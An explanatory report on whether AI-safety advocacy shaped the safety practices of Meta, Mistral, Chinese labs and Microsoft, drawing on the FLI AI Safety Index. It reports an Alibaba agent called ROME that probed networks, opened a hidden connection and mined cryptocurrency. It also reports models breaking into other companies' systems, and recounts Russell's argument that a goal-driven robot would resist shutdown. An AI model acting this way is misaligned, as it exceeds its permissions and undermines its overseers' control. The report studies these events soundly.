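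LeCun explained his reasons in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Humans have that urge because they evolved as social primates, whereas a machine would have only the drives its makers gave it. Stuart Russell replied online that even without such an urge, a robot told only to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun answered that only a fool would give a powerful machine a single goal and no safeguards, and that engineers would correct their mistakes as they found them. By then the two men disagreed mostly about whether engineers would have the chance to make those corrections.

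Only two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science, are among the first 260 or so signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). Zuckerberg said in a 2024 interview that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI, and called deception by the AI itself one of the "longer-term theoretical risks".

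By the time LeCun left in November 2025, Meta had put Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Shortly before joining, Wang had written a paper on superintelligence with Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Meta's AI work now has a leader with a clear link to the outreach network, though he arrived more than a decade after LeCun's lab opened.

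### What Meta does now

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025 and a second version in April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades labs on safety, the second version covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The index also reports that when Meta's staff think a model could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, they hold workshops with experts to work out how, then design tests for those scenarios. Teams for preparedness, alignment, adversarial testing and AI security do this work.

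Meta used this process on Muse Spark, its flagship model in the spring of 2026. Testers also examined a version trained to help with anything, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. They concluded that the model reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and that the risk fell to "moderate or lower" with them. Meta released the model with safeguards and published a report. Anthropic had taken much the same steps with Claude Opus 4 a year earlier.

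The new framework is weaker in one important respect. It says to develop or deploy "with mitigations", where the old one said "Stop" if a model in development reached the critical level and "Do not release" at the high level. The Index's reviewers also found that Meta's board has no power over deployment decisions, and that the company had enforced an agreement barring a former employee from criticising it.

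Some of the new practice probably came from OpenAI. Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers in the summer of 2025, including Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT and became the new division's chief scientist. Meta now has a "Preparedness" team and promises to publish a "model spec", a document describing how a model should behave. OpenAI used both names first. Meta says its spec will cover whether models accept being shut down and refrain from seeking power by coercion. LeCun, who has since left Meta, had thought such worries were foolish.

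### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Mensch came from DeepMind and the other two from Meta. Mensch must have heard about AGI at DeepMind, where Shane Legg had built a community around it. But he told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in AGI.

Mistral promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish a safety framework and had not done so two years later. The Future of Life Institute found no account of tests for dangerous abilities in Mistral Large 3, the company's flagship model. Defence work brings in 10 to 15 per cent of Mistral's revenue, and Mensch has said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". He believes that an elected government has more right than a supplier to decide how its army uses AI. That is a serious argument about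 who should hold power, but the supplier still has a duty to find out what its product can do.

### The Chinese labs

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, has given few interviews. The two long ones he gave to the Chinese outlet 36Kr are about curiosity, open research and the pursuit of AGI. DeepSeek has no published safety framework, and its V4 model report does not mention testing whether the model would help people with weapons. In January 2025, security researchers found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open, with more than a million records, including users' conversations. The researchers had trouble finding anyone at the company to tell, but DeepSeek closed the database within about half an hour of their attempts.

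Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma heard the warning about AI from Musk on a stage in Shanghai in August 2019. Ma said he did not think AI was a threat and joked that the letters stood for "Alibaba Intelligence". Eddie Wu, the current chief executive, announced in 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. Wu accepts the part of Soares's argument that makes the case for building such machines, which does not include the warning.

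Alibaba has nonetheless published a paper containing one of the more useful accident reports in the industry. During a routine training run, an experimental agent called ROME probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do any of this. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic, and the researchers noticed that it coincided with particular training episodes.

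The ROME incident bears on LeCun's dispute with Russell. The agent had no evolved urge to dominate, yet it acquired resources its task did not require, as Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that goal-directed machines would. It may only have stumbled on the behaviour while trying actions at random, and ordinary security caught it, as LeCun would have expected. But the firewall that caught it was meant to catch thieves, and the researchers had not been looking for this behaviour.

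Z.ai has a safety centre with more than ten technical staff, who work mainly on immediate problems such as users tricking the model. The company told the Index's compilers that it has an internal strategy for the risks of AGI, but it has not published the strategy. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it can be built safely. No leader of the other eight labs in the Index signed. Zhang's signature is evidence that he has encountered the arguments and may accept them, but not that they have changed the company's decisions, since Z.ai continues to build more capable models.

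### Moonshot's training data

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023 after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. He has no documented early contact with the outreach. In October 2026, according to The Next Web, Moonshot took the precaution of removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

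The filtered model scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, and the unfiltered one would have scored 57.5 points higher, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, so the filtering is a modest limit on misuse. But few developers would accept a lower score on any test when customers compare scores to choose a model.

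The method suits a company that releases its models' weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the company's filters, and training that teaches a model to refuse is fairly easy to undo. Knowledge that a model never acquired is harder to add, though a determined attacker with the right data can try. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a group that Connor Leahy helped to found, had shown in 2025 that filtering out dangerous biology had this effect. Moonshot may have taken the idea from their paper, or its engineers may have thought of it themselves, since it is fairly obvious.

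The timing suggests that events in 2026 prompted the decision, which Chinese law probably did not require. In July OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models. American companies were building products on Chinese models while politicians called those models a security risk, so a Chinese developer also had commercial reasons to look careful.

### Summits, laws and customers

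The deadline for the Seoul commitments was the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its first framework a week before that summit and xAI published a draft just after it, which strongly suggests that the deadline prompted both documents. But there was no penalty for missing it, and two of the seven labs in the Index that signed, Mistral and Z.ai, have not published a framework. The other two labs in the Index, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign.

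The European Union's AI Act is binding, and companies can follow a voluntary code to help show that they comply. The code lists four risks they should always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Mistral signed the code and Meta refused, yet Meta has a framework and Mistral does not. Whether a company signed was therefore a poor guide to its practice, at least before 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine companies. California's law probably affected Meta more. It requires large developers to publish a framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and Meta published its second framework a few months after the law took effect.

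Chinese AI regulation is stricter than its reputation abroad, but it mostly covers matters other than the extreme risks of advanced models. Companies must register their algorithms, assess the security of a service before launch and label AI-generated content. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek therefore test before release, largely for forbidden content. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule dealt with the extreme risks in June 2026. A draft standard in Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among a model's dangerous abilities, but requires evaluation only for cyberattacks.

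The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, is too recent to explain anything described so far. Reuters reported on 3 December that Meta and five other companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Meta already has the teams, but the Index's reviewers had faulted it for having no way to audit its framework, so hiring an auditor would be a real change. The accord followed a summer in which models from several labs broke into other companies' systems during tests. CNN reported in August that one of those models was Meta's.

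Customers give labs reasons both for and against caution. Wang has said that people will not trust Meta with an assistant that knows them intimately unless the company behaves responsibly. Mistral's military customers want the company to stay out of their decisions.

### Whether the rules came from the outreach

The outreach's ideas can reach a lab through rules even if its founder rejected them, as the Seoul commitments show most clearly. Companies that signed them agreed to say which risks would be intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model that poses those risks. Anthropic had made similar commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which came from a scheme by Paul Christiano's researchers. The British government, which had pressed companies for such policies since 2023, took its advice partly from people with the same background. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work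 on human feedback for language models, and Jade Leung, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and then at OpenAI, joined its AI Safety Institute. Without this network, governments would still have held meetings about AI after ChatGPT, but they would probably have asked companies for something else.

California's law has a similar origin. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode, a youth organisation, sponsored an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Encode then backed the weaker bill that passed. Outreach is therefore part of the reason California requires Meta to write a framework.

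The outreach had a partial influence on European regulation. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated uses such as hiring and credit but had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute lobbied to include them, and the release of ChatGPT made that case much easier to argue. Yoshua Bengio led one of the groups that wrote the EU's code of practice for these models. He had attended the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, but he says he became alarmed in 2023 because of what the new models could do. The EU would very likely have regulated AI without the outreach, whose influence is easiest to see in the code's use of the phrase "loss of control".

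Those words have reached China too. In September 2025, Chinese regulators published a governance framework that calls for preventing any loss of control that could threaten human survival. Yi Zeng, a Beijing professor who signed the 2023 statement, has advised on AI ethics and governance for years. Brian Tse, another signatory, worked with Bostrom's institute before founding Concordia AI, a Beijing company that promotes AI safety. But the Chinese state has long had its own reasons for wanting to control technology, and the rules it enforces most strictly grew out of its supervision of the internet.

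The outreach contributed least to the accord, because accidents came first. Still, officials who wanted outside auditors in 2026 could turn to groups such as METR, which already knew how to examine a lab.

### Suleyman and Microsoft's code

Staff who change companies can spread habits between them more directly than laws do. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had pushed for an ethics and safety board, left Google in 2022 to start Inflection, a chatbot company, and signed the extinction statement while running it. In 2024 he took over Microsoft's consumer AI business, and in late 2025 he set up a team there to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence".

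In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal, the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around a rule. DeepMind's safety team had already worked on making AI systems accept shutdown in 2016.

The title alone makes Suleyman's influence likely. Whether the outreach had influence through him is harder to establish, because superintelligence was only one of his worries at DeepMind. Microsoft also had its own history with the subject. Eric Horvitz, now its chief scientific officer, organised a panel of academics in 2008 and 2009 to consider the long-term future of AI. The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion but recommended more research on keeping AI systems understandable and controllable. Horvitz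 and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, also signed the 2023 statement.

When the draft appeared, Microsoft had not yet used it in training and planned to use a revised version from 2027. Mensch and Suleyman both worked at DeepMind, but only Suleyman brought its worries about control to his next company.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades labs about twice a year, and the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index covers nine, not including Moonshot or Microsoft. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. They also sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The column on founders in the table below does not come from the Index.

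| Lab | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Founder worried before starting the lab | Answered the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Not known | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Not known | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Not known | No |
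| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not known | No |

The four labs with a worried founder have an average grade of 1.90, and the other five average 0.77. If the grades had nothing to do with founders, the probability that the top three labs would all have worried founders would be about 5 per cent, since only four of the 84 possible trios consist entirely of such labs.

That calculation ignores xAI, which came seventh. A fairer one adds up the places of all four labs with worried founders, which gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 7 = 13. Of the 126 ways to choose four places out of nine, seven add up to 13 or less, so a result at least this good would happen by chance about 5.6 per cent of the time. The December 2025 edition graded eight labs and put xAI fourth (Fortune, 2025). Labs with worried founders therefore held the top four places, which would happen by chance once in 70 times, or 1.4 per cent of the time. xAI's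 fall over seven months made the pattern four times as likely to arise by chance.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how companies manage risk. In the ratings that TIME reported in July 2025, Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded. SaferAI does its own scoring, but the Index uses SaferAI's indicators to judge frameworks, so the two are not fully independent.

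### Why the grades prove little about founders

Nationality explains much of the gap. Five of the nine labs belong to American companies, and Meta is the only one of those five without a worried founder. Meta ranked fourth of the five, well ahead of xAI. The comparison group's low average comes mainly from three Chinese companies and a French one, which differ from the leaders in laws, money and customers as well as in what their founders had read.

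Whether a company answered the institute's questions predicts its rank even better than who founded it. The five companies that replied took the first five places, which would happen by chance once in 126 times. Careful companies may be more willing to reply, but replying is also an indicator itself and gives the graders information they would not otherwise have. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it sent no answers.

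The labs are also connected through their staff. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Meta hired from OpenAI, and Mistral's chief executive came from DeepMind. A practice that spreads with staff will raise several scores at once, so the nine scores contain less information than nine independent ones would.

The Future of Life Institute, which produced the ratings and organised the Puerto Rico conference, also comes from the movement whose influence this report examines. At least six of the seven graders signed the 2023 extinction statement, and the institute credits one of them, David Krueger, with initiating it. One of the six areas it grades is "existential safety", and one indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 call to ban superintelligence, which the institute organised. Labs founded by people from the same network were likely to do well on these criteria.

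This kind of bias does not fully explain the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still ranked highest in the "current harms" area, which relies heavily on standard tests of how models behave. Z.ai and Alibaba followed with a C-, and xAI and Mistral failed. Z.ai also got an F for existential safety despite Zhang's signature.

The more serious difficulty is that the Index assesses documents rather than safety culture itself. The Future of Life Institute concedes that this focus "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The Index shows that Meta has a preparedness team, for example, but not how Meta responds when the team asks for more time. Tests of a model have a related limit. Kroll and colleagues point out that good test results describe a component, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

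The grades may also change what they measure. The Future of Life Institute publishes them to put "reputational pressure" on companies, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was among the reports that brought the rankings to a wider audience. If Meta improved its documents partly to climb from sixth place to fourth, outreach still influenced the company long after LeCun had dismissed the arguments behind it.

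### Practice without the early contact

Much ordinary safety practice did not depend on Yudkowsky or Bostrom. All these companies try to stop their models from producing at least some harmful content, because laws forbid it or advertisers or customers object to it. Adversarial testing and rewards for people who report flaws came from computer security. Alibaba publicly reported its accident, and Moonshot accepted a lower score to make its model less capable at hacking, though no founder of either company is known to have feared AI.

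Practices aimed at preventing catastrophe are much rarer in this group. Of the five labs in the Index without a worried founder, only Meta reported testing its flagship model for help with biological weapons before release. It did so after the Seoul commitments, California's law and the arrival of staff from OpenAI, and the outreach contributed to all three. Moonshot's decision is the best counterexample, but it came after models had broken into real companies, when the danger was clear without philosophical arguments. In 2016, nine years before Meta published any framework, DeepMind had a team studying how machines might resist being switched off.
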